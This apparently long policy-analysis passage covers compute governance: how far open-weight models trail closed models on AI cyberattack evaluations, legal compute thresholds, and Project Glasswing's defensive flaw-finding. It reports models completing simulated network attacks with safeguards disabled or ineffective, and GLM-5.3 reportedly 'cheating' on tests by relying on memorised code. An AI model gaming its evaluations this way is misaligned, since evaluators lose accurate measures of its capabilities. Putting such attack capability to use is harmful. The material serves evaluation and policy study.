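The lag also depends on the test. For GLM-5.3, which Z.ai launched in August, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology estimated a lag of about four months, while Barry found six to seven. The Straits Times reports that in Anthropic's own tests GLM-5.3 produced working attacks in 12% of attempts, compared with 14% for Mythos, which suggests a very short lag. GLM-5.3 completed only three of 13 multi-stage attacks designed by the security company Irregular. Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026) adds that Irregular had seen this progression in closed models starting with GPT-5.2, which came out eight months before GLM-5.3.

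Some tests may overstate what models can do. Irregular asked GLM-5.3 to find flaws planted in open-source code, and in roughly 80% of the successful runs that researchers examined, the model was helped by code it had memorised. Irregular has seen the same behaviour in closed models, so memorisation inflates scores for both open and closed models, though not necessarily by the same amount.

Kimi K3 may have brought the running date, depending on how diffuse compute is defined. The model is too large for the cluster that the draft treaty exempts, but a company with three servers could run it, as could anyone who rents them. If the general lag of 6 to 12 months for a single gaming card holds for this attack, the first model that can complete it on one card could arrive between October 2026 and April 2027. The lag may be longer for cyber skills, and the attack would be slow on one card, since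 AISI allowed 100 million tokens per attempt.

The April and July results also differ in whether the public can use the models without safeguards. The evaluators disabled the closed US models' safeguards for the test, but the public versions have them switched on. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of the attacks. A cheap open-weight model also lets an attacker try repeatedly. AISI put the cost of one full run at about $85 for Claude Opus 4.6, $46 for GLM-5.2 and $1.19 for DeepSeek V4-Pro. On a real network, someone might notice repeated failures, but the simulated network has no penalty for setting off alarms.

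GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI began releasing in September 2026, has since solved a harder target, AISI's Zero Energy network, in every completed run, although the network's designers had planted no route in. If open-weight models lag by 4 to 7 months, one would solve it between January and April 2027. But AISI warns that its measured lag does not predict whether open-weight models will match the large jumps that closed models have made since April. The result should also be discounted somewhat, because Help Net Security reports that a faulty router setting gave the models an easier start than AISI intended and that no human team was defending the network.

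### How governments could lose the option

Rules on compute can fail when either the training date or the running date passes. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett lists fifteen ways they can fail, in four groups, and judges how hard each would be to reverse.

| Group | Almost impossible to reverse | Difficult to reverse | Reversible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | | Losing track of existing chips; losing track of new production | Defeat of the monitoring on chips |
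| Training limits | Continued algorithmic progress; new kinds of AI and longer reasoning | Distributed training; failure of limits on research | |
| Dangerous models | Developing one; releasing one; releasing one that can operate on its own | | |
| Politics | | Dependence on AI and public support for it; geopolitical change | Lobbying by AI companies; refusal of inspections; weak enforcement |

A government can repair a monitoring system, reverse a decision about inspections and, with enough effort, recover some hidden chips. But it cannot make researchers forget a method, or prove to a rival that it has deleted every copy of a model, even if it has. Barnett calls verified deletion an unsolved problem, partly because ordinary training leaves many copies of the weights on different chips.

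Some failures also cause or worsen others. In Barnett's analysis, eight of the other fourteen could lead directly to someone developing a catastrophically dangerous model. Better algorithms, for example, reduce the compute needed to train such a model, which makes untracked chips a bigger problem because fewer are needed. Once the model exists, governments have to control running models as well as training them, which means monitoring even small clusters.

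His broad definition of "catastrophically dangerous" includes models that could cause a catastrophe directly, models that could substantially help to build one that does, and models that people could modify to do either. On this definition, the adapting date matters as much as the running date, because an open-weight model that looks harmless counts as dangerous from the day it appears if cheap fine-tuning could make it dangerous. Critics could reasonably say that the definition covers a great many useful models, depending on how much help or modification counts.

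Barnett also argues that governments cannot identify the points of no return in advance. Nobody knows how many untracked chips are too many, or what a model will be able to do before someone trains it. There is also no reliable test of whether a model could set off dangerous AI development by itself. He concludes that governments should act early, while the measures are still fairly cheap.

The formula supports part of this argument. Analysts can estimate *B*, and can estimate *a* within a wide range, but *C* for a new danger is unknown until a company has trained a model that shows the danger. This uncertainty is a reason to prepare early, but it does not determine how early or how much a government should spend, because the same argument would have applied in 2020 and will still apply in 2030.

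How long the option lasts also depends on what a government wants from it. Barnett writes about a verified international halt, in which one undetected training run could defeat the purpose. He acknowledges that his measures are less useful to governments that would accept much less assurance. A government that only wants to know about the largest projects could lose track of thousands of small clusters and still get most of what it needs.

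### Forecasts since 2023

The 80,000 Hours interview with Heim contains one of the earlier public estimates of how long compute governance has before people can train very dangerous models on home computers. In the episode's introduction, the estimate is "a decade or two". In the conversation itself, the host, Rob Wiblin, spoke of five or ten years.

Wiblin asked when an individual could train a model like GPT-4 with $100,000 of hardware. Heim started from a cost of $100 million, assumed that algorithmic efficiency doubles every year and price performance every two years, and arrived at seven to eight years. Putting his rates into the formula gives a slightly shorter time:

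ln(1,000) ÷ ln(2 × 1.41) ≈ 6.6 years

He thought it would probably take longer. New ideas might become harder to find, and his doubling rate for algorithms came from image recognition rather than language models. Companies had also begun to hide their methods, and the memory on chips was growing more slowly than their speed. Wiblin replied that such obstacles cause little delay when costs fall exponentially, since the falling costs make up for a fourfold setback in a year or two.

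So far costs have fallen faster than Heim assumed. By July 2025, about 1.3 × 10²³ FLOP was enough to match GPT-4 on the test index that Aaron Scher used. That much compute costs about $350,000 at GPT-4's original rental price, adjusted for two years of cheaper hardware. Heim's rates imply about $9 million for that date. The comparison leaves out salaries and failed experiments, but even if the true cost were ten times higher, it would still be less than half of that $9 million.

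However, matching GPT-4 has not proved to be the dangerous step. Wiblin said then that he worried more about its successors, each of which might need ten times as much compute. At Heim's rates, each such step adds 2.2 years. A forecast can therefore underestimate how fast the cost of a particular model falls and still be roughly right about when home computers become dangerous. The table's dates for one RTX 4090 and a model like Grok 4 fall 5 to 14 years after the interview, which overlaps both Wiblin's range and the episode's.

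### The precedent of cryptography

Governments have already lost control of strong encryption, a technology that was expensive to develop and free to copy. For decades after the Second World War, the United States and its allies kept a near-monopoly on it, partly because it needed special machines or costly mainframes. Academic researchers published public-key methods, including RSA, in the late 1970s, but personal computers were still too slow for ordinary people to make much use of them. By the early 1990s, personal computers were fast enough and free encryption software was spreading over the internet. The US government gave up most of its export restrictions in 2000.

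The methods were public for more than a decade before most people had the hardware to run them. During that period, scarce computing power limited their use in a way the law could not. Open-weight models too large for a home computer are in a similar position today, but comparable models that fit on a gaming card follow only about half a year later.

Encryption is an imperfect comparison for two reasons. It mainly protects the person who uses it, so losing control of it did far less harm than officials had feared. Losing control of a technology that made attacks easier would have done more. Extra computing power also matters much less in encryption. A message properly encrypted on a cheap laptop is as safe from a government's supercomputers as one encrypted on an expensive machine, but the owner of a large cluster can still run better AI models, and more copies of them, than the owner of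 a laptop.

### Capabilities that never become catastrophic

Heim said in the same interview that a capability can spread to everyone without causing a catastrophe. By the time anyone can train a given future model, he said, it may no longer be dangerous, because defenders will have better ones. He added that most people don't want to do harm, just as most people who could buy a gun don't use one to kill.

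Few of the people who can run a dangerous model would want to use it for mass harm, but their number grows in proportion to the number with access. Suppose a million people can run the model, one in 100,000 of them wants to use it for mass harm, and one in ten of those has whatever else the plan requires. That leaves one person, which is already too many if a single success would be catastrophic. If cheaper hardware raises the number with access to a hundred million, the same proportions leave a hundred people.

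Harms differ greatly in what they require besides a capable model. A biological weapon takes materials, equipment and practical laboratory skill, none of which comes with a model's weights. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had money, laboratories and trained scientists, but its 1993 anthrax attack injured nobody because it had grown a harmless vaccine strain. The case shows how hard such a project is even for a rich group, but the cult's error came from a lack of knowledge, which a capable model supplies. How much of the difficulty would remain with good advice is an empirical question, and written tests of a model don't measure it. Where materials are the main obstacle, a government may do better to control the materials than the compute.

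Cyberattacks have fewer physical bottlenecks, so the date when diffuse hardware can run a capable model is closer to the date of possible harm. An attacker still needs a way into the network and has to get past defenders who may be using better models. In "The Last Ones", the evaluators gave the models that initial access.

Automated AI research needs no laboratory or rare materials either, and Barnett is especially worried about it because a model that can do it could speed up algorithmic progress just by running. The main constraint is compute. Based on Epoch AI's memory figures, 16 H100s could hold about 170 conversations at once with a 40-billion-parameter model, while a cluster of 100,000 could hold about a million. As long as large companies are free to do the same research, small groups would add little to it. An international halt would stop the large clusters, and 170 conversations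 could then be a meaningful share of the remaining research.

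## Do the compute thresholds in laws and treaty proposals keep up?

The thresholds now in law are meant for the largest models and are far too high to cover training on diffuse hardware. The European Union's threshold is 10²⁵ FLOP and three American states use 10²⁶, roughly 200 and 2,000 times what 16 H100s could perform in 90 days. More models exceed any fixed threshold as developers spend more, but better methods also let developers stay below it with models that would once have exceeded it.

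### What a training threshold is for

A training-compute threshold is an "initial filter" (Heim and Koessler, *Training Compute Thresholds*, 2024) that selects models for closer examination and does not measure how dangerous they are. A developer knows roughly how much compute a training run will use before it starts, and a cloud company can check the figure without seeing the model. Tests of what a model can do are better evidence of danger, but nobody can run them until the model exists, and researchers disagree about which tests are adequate. Heim and Koessler would therefore use compute to decide which models to test, and the test results to decide most of the safety measures. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) likewise gives compute, capability and risk thresholds separate functions, so none can replace the others.

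Other laws use similar filters. The EU requires online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users to assess the risks they pose to society, even if a platform has done no harm.

When a threshold covers a harmless model, the harm done depends on the duty it triggers. If developers only have to register or report, the result is some unnecessary paperwork, as *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) argues in defence of thresholds. Banning the same model would do much more harm.

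### The thresholds in late 2026

The EU's AI Act still had its original threshold of 10²⁵ as of 27 July 2026, according to the European Commission's *Article 51*. California's SB 53 uses 10²⁶ (unofficial copy in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025), as does the amended text of New York's RAISE Act, published by the New York State Senate. Illinois has adopted the same threshold, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) gives the dates for the Illinois law.

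| Rule or proposal | Status | Training compute above | What the developer must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | In force | 10²⁵ FLOP | Notify the Commission within two weeks, test the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, keep the model secure |
| California SB 53 | Signed September 2025 | 10²⁶ | Publish a report on each new model and report safety incidents within 15 days; if yearly revenue exceeds $500 million, also publish and follow a safety framework |
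| New York RAISE Act | Takes effect January 2027 | 10²⁶ | Much the same, but report incidents within 72 hours; if revenue exceeds $500 million, also file a disclosure statement every two years |
| Illinois SB 315 | Takes effect January 2027 | 10²⁶ | Disclose information to the state; from 2028, large developers also need a safety framework and audits |
| US Executive Order 14110 | Revoked January 2025 | 10²⁶, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences | Notify the government, report how the weights are protected, share safety test results |
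| Scher and colleagues, monitored training | Proposed | 10²² | Get approval and accept monitoring |
| Scher and colleagues, banned training | Proposed | 10²⁴ | Not train the model |

A model above the EU threshold is only presumed to pose systemic risk. Its provider can contest this by showing that the model's capabilities pose no such risk, according to *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025). The Commission can also designate a model that used less compute, based on criteria such as its training data and number of users. The state laws don't allow such a designation for a model below 10²⁶.

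The rules also differ in which compute they count. California and New York include fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, and an introductory note to the EU Act also mentions the compute used to generate artificial training data. Heim and Koessler would count only the main training run, because fine-tuning usually adds only about 1% more compute. That argument has weakened as developers have come to rely on reinforcement learning.

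Everyone depends on the developers' own compute figures. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* finds that neither the EU nor the United States has set up an independent technical way to check them.

### More models above the line

Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast how many models will exceed each threshold. They projected the world's total AI compute, which grows about 4.1-fold a year in their median case. They assumed that training released models would use 40% of this compute in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028. They divided the training compute among models of different sizes, following the pattern of 2017 to 2023. In 2023, about 90% of training compute went to models within a factor of ten of the largest. They ran the calculation 1,000 times, varying their assumptions about growth and about the largest model's share.

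The first two forecast columns below show Kumar and Manning's medians, with 90% intervals in brackets. The last two show how much compute it would take to match a 10²⁵ FLOP model from the end of 2024 if requirements fall threefold or sixfold a year.

| End of year | Models above 10²⁵ FLOP | Models above 10²⁶ FLOP | Equally capable model, 3-fold fall | Equally capable model, 6-fold fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
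| 2024 | 23 (18 to 27) | 0 | 10²⁵ | 10²⁵ |
| 2025 | 45 (32 to 64) | 7 (3 to 11) | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 1.7 × 10²⁴ |
| 2026 | 77 (51 to 119) | 24 (12 to 38) | 1.1 × 10²⁴ | 2.8 × 10²³ |
| 2027 | 117 (76 to 201) | 47 (27 to 81) | 3.7 × 10²³ | 4.6 × 10²² |
| 2028 | 165 (103 to 306) | 81 (45 to 148) | 1.2 × 10²³ | 7.7 × 10²¹ |

In the median forecast, 22 new models exceed the EU threshold in 2025 and 48 in 2028, so the regulator's workload grows faster each year. Not all of them would come under the Act, because some will never be on sale in Europe and some image or video generators may not count as general-purpose. But the Act could also apply to companies that modify somebody else's model, and the forecast leaves these out.

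Kumar and Manning tested their method on the years 2020 to 2023, and every actual count fell within their intervals. This is a weak test because they built the method with data from the same years. Their figure for 2024 was close to the 24 models Epoch AI had found, but they had set the size of that year's largest model to match the data. Epoch AI's database omits many less prominent models, so their medians are more likely to be too low than too high.

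The forecast for the number of models above 10²⁶ may be too high. In 2026 the law firm Crowell & Moring wrote that only a handful of models exceeded that figure, while the median forecast was 7 by the end of 2025 and 24 by the end of 2026. Companies often keep their training compute secret, so the true count may be higher. The firm cites analysts who expect about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030.

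### Capable models below it

The opposite problem is that models near the frontier can fall below the thresholds. In 2025, Scher and colleagues described two open-weight models, the Chinese reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, as near the frontier. They estimate that DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train and gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10²⁴. The estimate for gpt-oss-120B is half the EU threshold and a twentieth of the American ones, and the model fits on a single H100.

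The compute needed for older capabilities is further below the threshold. Training GPT-4, released in 2023, took twice as much compute as the EU threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, but by July 2025 a developer could match it on Aaron Scher's test index with about a 77th of the threshold. If GPT-4 was worth examining because of what it could do, the threshold no longer covers models like it.

A lower threshold for a dangerous field doesn't fully solve this. The US order's threshold of 10²³ for biological models would have missed AlphaFold 2, which used less. Heim and Koessler are unsure whether such thresholds make sense. Specialised biology tools generally need about a hundredth as much compute as general-purpose models, so a threshold low enough to cover them could also cover many laboratories. Researchers have also found less evidence that extra compute reliably improves these tools.

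### Hooker's and Ball's objections

In 2024 the computer scientist Sara Hooker questioned training compute as a proxy for risk and warned that thresholds might quickly become obsolete. Heim and Koessler agree that the proxy is crude, but reply that existing rules mostly use it to trigger reports and tests, and that regulators can update the numbers. Their reply is stronger for harmless models above the threshold, since later tests can clear them, than for dangerous models below it, which the law may never require anyone to test.

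Hooker also objects that a threshold ignores compute used at inference, when a model reasons for longer before answering. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that improvements made after the main training run can raise performance as much as using 5 to 20 times the training compute. At the top of that range, a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP would perform like one trained with 2 × 10²⁵, which is above the EU threshold. They suggest setting the threshold about ten times lower as a safety margin, but that would not fully cover a 20-fold gain. In 2024 they doubted that such improvements would let a model skip several generations, but reasoning models have since become standard.

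The margin also has to cover users with very different hardware. Someone with a large cluster can let a model reason far longer than someone with one gaming card, so a model trained with a given amount of compute may be dangerous on the cluster but harmless on the card.

Hooker's other specific objection is that someone who fine-tunes or distils a strong model adds little compute of their own. According to JD Supra, New York's original RAISE Act covered models distilled from a larger one if the compute cost more than $5 million. The amended definitions have no such clause.

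California's wording leaves a similar gap for fine-tuning. The law counts the original training run toward a modified model's compute, but it defines a "frontier developer" as one that has itself used, or intends to use, more than 10²⁶ operations. So someone who downloads a giant model and fine-tunes it on a gaming card appears to have none of a frontier developer's duties.

The policy analyst Dean Ball objects to rules that single out individual models. He and the legal scholar Ketan Ramakrishnan proposed in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025) that rules should apply to large AI developers as companies. Such rules could cover gpt-oss-120B because OpenAI is a large developer, however little compute it used to train the model.

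The state laws give extra duties to developers with more than $500 million in revenue, but only if they have trained, or started to train, a model above 10²⁶ operations. Even then, the safety framework applies only to their models above that threshold. OpenAI can therefore have the full set of duties for its largest models and none of them for gpt-oss-120B.

New York originally defined a large developer as one that had spent over $100 million on compute to train frontier models. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* explains that the amendment replaced this definition with the revenue test. A start-up that spends a billion dollars of investors' money on training but sells nothing would have counted as a large developer under the original test but not under the new one, though it would still have to publish basic reports and disclose incidents.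 Neither test covers a small developer that builds a dangerous model at modest cost.

### Moving the number

Regulators have reasons both to lower and to raise a compute threshold over time. Better algorithms are a reason to lower it, since less compute now produces the same capability. But they also let more start-ups and universities reach any given capability, so lowering the threshold puts duties on more small organisations. Cheaper chips let more developers reach the threshold, which is a reason to raise it. Regulators might also raise it if tests show that models of a certain size are harmless, or if society gets better at defending itself.

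The EU Act requires the Commission to amend its threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art, which the Commission can do without a new law. The Act lists "algorithmic improvements or increased hardware efficiency" as reasons, though Heim and Koessler note that these have different effects. Because the Act also defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models, Heim and Koessler read it as implying that the threshold should rise with the frontier. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites a recommendation to raise it to 10²⁶. A higher threshold would reduce the Commission's workload but exclude even more models that can run on diffuse hardware.

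California and New York have weaker procedures. California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to change the definitions by January 2027 and every year after that, but it cannot change them itself. Its recommendations are meant to keep "frontier model" applying to models at the frontier, which also suggests a higher threshold. New York's new AI office will include any recommended changes in its yearly reports from 2028.

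A threshold could instead move automatically. Kumar and Manning describe a rule that covers every model trained with at least a tenth of the compute of the largest so far, with the regulator updating the threshold every three months. They forecast that 14 to 16 new models a year would qualify in the median case, with almost no growth through 2028, which would keep the regulator's workload steady. But if the largest training run is Grok 4's, at 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, the threshold is already 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, more than GPT-4 used, and each larger run raises it further. Such a rule suits dangers that come from having the best model, but works badly for capabilities that stay dangerous after better models appear.

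Regulators could also lower the threshold as efficiency improves. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, suggest using a broad set of capability tests to decide by how much. If a new model matched an older one with a fifth of the compute, as GPT-5 roughly did with Grok 4, regulators could cut a limit of 10²⁵ to 2 × 10²⁴. They would still want a substantial safety margin, because the tests are imprecise. A fixed yearly formula would be much riskier, because estimates of annual progress differ so widely. Over two years, 3-fold annual progress implies a 9-fold cut, while 60-fold progress implies a 3,600-fold cut.

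Scher and colleagues would also ban research into more efficient training, to slow the progress that makes thresholds obsolete. However, this would restrict what people may study as well as what they may build. They also propose setting thresholds low from the start, since nobody knows how much compute a dangerous capability needs, and letting negotiators revise them.

### Which repairs reach diffuse compute

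Most of the capable models that run on diffuse hardware come from companies with large clusters, and a rule can apply to these models before release. A lower threshold would help. At 10²⁴ FLOP, the EU's rule would cover both DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B, which each took far more than a few servers to train. Capability tests and duties on large developers could cover smaller models too, but for open-weight models the tests would have to come before publication.

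A developer who wants to comply will report a training run of any size, even on diffuse hardware, but an inspector can enforce a threshold against an unwilling developer only if someone can observe the run. The table shows how much training a cluster could do in 90 days at 40% of its peak speed on 16-bit numbers.

| Cluster | Training compute in 90 days | Above 10²⁵ FLOP? |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 H100s | 3.1 × 10²⁵ | Yes |
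| 1,000 H100s | 3.1 × 10²⁴ | No |
| 100 H100s | 3.1 × 10²³ | No |
| 16 H100s | 4.9 × 10²² | No |

Satellite images reliably show only sites with about 10,000 H100s or more, so enforcing even the present EU threshold depends partly on records from chip sellers and cloud companies. Enforcing a threshold of 10²⁴ depends on them more heavily. The largest cluster that Scher and colleagues exempt could already exceed their monitoring threshold of 10²² in 90 days, so their treaty would require approval for some runs that inspectors might never see.

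Repeated cuts would bring the EU to the same point. Suppose it kept lowering its threshold to cover whatever 10²⁵ FLOP could produce at the end of 2024. The number would fall to 4.9 × 10²² after:

ln(10²⁵ ÷ 4.9 × 10²²) ÷ ln 3 ≈ 4.8 years

That is late 2029 at the threefold rate. At the sixfold rate it takes only three years, until the end of 2027. From then on, 16 H100s could train a model of that capability, and lowering the threshold further would add duties that officials could rarely enforce.

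California's legislature acknowledged in its findings that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose a catastrophic risk and need further legislation. A training threshold would also do little to restrain people who modify public models. Fine-tuning gpt-oss-120B on 10 million tokens takes about 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, because the model uses only about 5 billion of its parameters for each token. This is roughly 1/30,000 of the lowest threshold proposed.

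## Can governable compute be used to defend against misuse of diffuse compute?

Companies with large clusters usually have the most capable models first, so they can use these models to strengthen defences before similar ones run on diffuse hardware. Anthropic tried this in April 2026, when it gave about 50 organisations early access to Claude Mythos Preview so that they could find and fix flaws in widely used software. The model found flaws much faster than people could fix them. By November, Anthropic knew of fixes for only one in eight of the flaws it had reported to open-source projects. By then, an open-weight model had also completed the simulated network attack that Mythos Preview was the first to complete.

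### The argument and what it assumes

The case for defence has four steps, and each depends on an assumption that can fail.

| Step | What it assumes | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| A large developer meets a dangerous capability first | The capability takes a lot of compute, and the developer tests for it | A small specialised model has it first, or nobody notices it before release |
| The capability takes time to spread | Nobody publishes or steals the weights | A leak ends the wait overnight |
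| Defenders protect likely targets in the meantime | They have the access, staff, money and permission to act | Repairs take longer than the capability takes to spread |
| Later attackers meet stronger defences | The capability helps defenders enough, and the protection reaches the targets | An attacker finds one target that nobody protected |

Better methods also improve the leaders' own models, so the leaders can keep an advantage over later attackers. Pilz and colleagues expect this advantage to be greatest against individuals. Authoritarian states and irresponsible companies could train models much closer to the frontier.

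A large developer can also defend by running more copies of its model than the attacker can, and running them faster, even if the model is no better than the attacker's. One per cent of the roughly 42 million H100-equivalents in data centres in September 2026 would be about 420,000, as many as in about 26,000 of the 16-chip clusters that Scher and colleagues' draft treaty would exempt.

Defence requires more than compute, however. Pilz and colleagues point out that companies may not develop defensive tools unless governments pay for them. Some tools also need legal permission, for instance to act inside a sensitive network without human approval of each decision. Governments also need early warning of dangerous capabilities, so Pilz and colleagues suggest requiring leading developers to test their models for them and share the results.

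### Preparing before a capability spreads

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the policy researcher Helen Toner calls the time lag between frontier models and widely available ones an "adaptation buffer". During this lag, defenders know what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare for it. They can use the newest AI models, as well as staff training, emergency plans and stocks of medical equipment.

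Toner sees two ways to lengthen the buffer. Developers can wait longer before publishing equivalent open-weight models, or researchers can get better at predicting dangerous capabilities. If a developer predicts a capability six months before building it, defenders gain six months without anyone having to restrict access.

The buffer can also disappear. Toner warns that a new technique might suddenly make models that people have already downloaded much better at hacking.

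*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) describes defenders' options more generally, distinguishing between changing which AI capabilities exist or spread and reducing the harm from capabilities that have already spread. It calls the second adaptation, by analogy with climate policy, where governments both cut emissions and build flood defences.

Adaptation can counter an attack at three points. Suppose a criminal uses AI to write convincing emails that trick a weapons manufacturer's staff into giving away their passwords. The company can make the attack harder to attempt by hiding its staff's contact details. It can make the attack less likely to succeed by training staff and limiting who can open sensitive files. It can reduce the damage from a successful theft by keeping some false documents on its servers, so that anyone buying the stolen documents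 cannot trust them.

Bernardi and colleagues describe adaptation as a repeating cycle in which society assesses a risk, chooses a response, carries it out and measures whether it worked. The cycle can be slow. Societies took decades to act on smoking after its harms were widely understood, while AI developers release new models every few months.

Using frontier models for defence is only one of the paper's nine recommendations. Many of its other measures, such as backup power for hospitals, need almost no compute and would still help if the attacker had the better model.

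### Which defenders get the strongest tools

A model that helps defenders find security flaws can also help attackers. IAPS's *Policy Actions for Enabling Cyber Defense Through Differential Access* therefore recommends promoting defenders' use of AI while limiting access to the most dangerous capabilities. A developer might offer a low-risk tool to everyone, restrict a riskier one to users it has vetted, and give the most dangerous one to only a few trusted organisations.

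Anthropic began near the restrictive end. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) lists 12 launch partners, including Anthropic itself. Most are large technology companies, such as Apple, Google and Microsoft, but the list also includes the bank JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic expanded the project in June, according to Davison's *Anthropic widens Project Glasswing reach* (2026). In October it expanded its Cyber Verification Program, through which security professionals can apply for one of three levels of access. It said that Project Glasswing's existing members would move to one of those levels.

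OpenAI has favoured broader access. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, reports that the company gave qualifying defenders tiered access to GPT-5.4-Cyber, a predecessor of GPT-6 Astra. According to IAPS's *Advancing America’s Cyber Strategy with Differential Access*, OpenAI's programme admits vetted companies and independent security professionals.

IAPS notes that federal agencies and operators of critical infrastructure appear less involved in these programmes. They still benefit indirectly, because a fix from Microsoft or Cisco protects every customer who installs it. But Lawfare argues that neither company has a concrete plan to turn access into better protection for the organisations that need it most. An article in War on the Rocks, a defence publication, proposes that the US government decide who gets full-strength cyber tools. Qualified defenders at agencies, infrastructure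 operators and cleared contractors would get access that officials could log and audit, and more defenders could be admitted quickly in an emergency.

Access also costs money. Sastry and colleagues suggested in 2024 that governments could steer public compute towards defensive research. For Project Glasswing, Anthropic committed up to $100 million in credits for using the model. It set the price for later use at $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens. At that price, the full $100 million would buy about 2.9 trillion tokens if a tenth of them were output. AISI allowed 100 million tokens for each attempt on its simulated company network, so the credits would cover about 29,000 jobs of that size.

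Anthropic also donated $4 million to open-source security organisations, enough to pay 20 software engineers for a year at $200,000 each. The credits are worth 25 times as much at list price, although they cost Anthropic less than that to provide. Most of the support therefore went to running the model, which turned out to be the easier part of the work.

### What Project Glasswing found and fixed

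The first update to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the project had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity by 22 May. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with Claude Opus 4.6.

Anthropic also used the model to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects. The model flagged 23,019 possible flaws and rated 6,202 of them high or critical in severity. Security firms, and in a few cases Anthropic, checked 1,752 of those 6,202. They confirmed that 1,587 were real and that 1,094 had been rated correctly. If the same share of the unchecked ones were rated correctly, the scan found about 3,900 high or critical flaws.

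Reporting and repairing them went much more slowly. Anthropic had reported an estimated 530 serious flaws to maintainers, who had fixed 75. It gave three explanations for the small number of repairs. Software developers usually get 90 days to repair a flaw before its finder publishes the details, and most of that time remained. Anthropic was also probably missing some repairs that nobody had announced. Finally, maintainers were overloaded, and some had asked the company to slow down.

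The first explanation can be tested with later totals, which include less serious flaws. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) quotes the figures for 22 May, and Anthropic (2026) gives those for 2 November.

| Date | Flaws reported | Open-source projects | Known repairs | Share repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22 May 2026 | 1,596 | 281 | 97 | 6% |
| 2 November 2026 | 5,087 | 680 | 629 | 12% |

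By 2 November, maintainers had known about the flaws in the first row for at least 164 days. Even if all 629 repairs were for those flaws, about 60% of the flaws would still have had no known repair. Some of the reports may have been mistaken, and Anthropic may have missed some repairs, but the 90-day window no longer explains the shortfall.

Between the two dates, Anthropic reported about 21 flaws a day and learned of about three repairs a day. At that repair rate, maintainers would need almost four years to clear the 4,458 outstanding flaws, even if Anthropic reported no more.

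The security company VulnCheck is more critical. Its *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counts 37,966 findings by November, of which Anthropic had marked only 217 as fixed. That was 15 more than VulnCheck researcher Patrick Garrity had counted in September in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026). News coverage repeated the figure of 217, including Poireault's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026).

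Comparing 217 with 37,966 probably exaggerates the failure. The larger number appears to include findings that nobody has checked, which Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) calls "candidates". Anthropic's count of repairs is also almost three times VulnCheck's. But VulnCheck has evidence of a problem with quality as well as speed. The maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, did not accept 19 of 34 published reports as vulnerabilities. Reviewing such reports takes up the time of maintainers, who are already the bottleneck.

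The security expert Bruce Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, denies that Mythos Preview finds flaws better than other models and says Anthropic has not released enough detail for others to check. If he is right, exclusive access gave defenders less of an advantage than Anthropic claimed. The problem of repairing flaws would remain, since it depends more on people than on the model.

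Organisations that fix their own code move faster than open-source projects, where repairs usually depend on volunteers. Companies whose staff could change the code directly patched more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks, using one of Anthropic's tools with Claude Opus 4.7, a model already on general sale.

### How long the buffer lasts

The time to spare can be written as:

margin = lag − (time to find + time to repair + time to install)

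If the margin is positive, the protection is in place before a comparable open-weight model appears. The table uses the lag AISI measured on cyber tasks, 4 to 7 months (120 to 210 days), and assumes that finding and confirming a flaw takes 30 days. Anthropic says serious flaws take two weeks to repair on average. Developers conventionally wait about 45 days after releasing a repair before publishing details, to give users time to install it. The installation times for the browser and the hospital are assumptions.

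| Software | Find | Repair | Install | Total | Margin with a 4-month lag | Margin with a 7-month lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Browser that updates itself | 30 days | 14 | 7 | 51 | 69 days | 159 days |
| Well-staffed open-source project | 30 | 14 | 45 | 89 | 31 | 121 |
| Overloaded open-source project | 30 | 90 | 45 | 165 | −45 | 45 |
| Hospital that updates once a year | 30 | 14 | 365 | 409 | −289 | −199 |

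The two-week average probably covers only flaws that somebody has already repaired. Since most of the flaws reported by 22 May had no known repair 164 days later, the typical repair time for open-source software may be longer than 164 days. Adding 30 days to find a flaw and 45 to install the repair gives at least 239 days, which is longer than even the seven-month lag.

The lag is uncertain. In April, Anthropic's Logan Graham said people should prepare for such capabilities to be widely available in "6, 12, 24 months", according to The News International's *Project Glasswing explained*. Kimi K3's weights came out only 3 to 4 months after Mythos Preview's success in the simulated attack. But Kimi K3 was much weaker than Mythos Preview at turning flaws into working attacks, so defenders may have longer to prepare for that skill.

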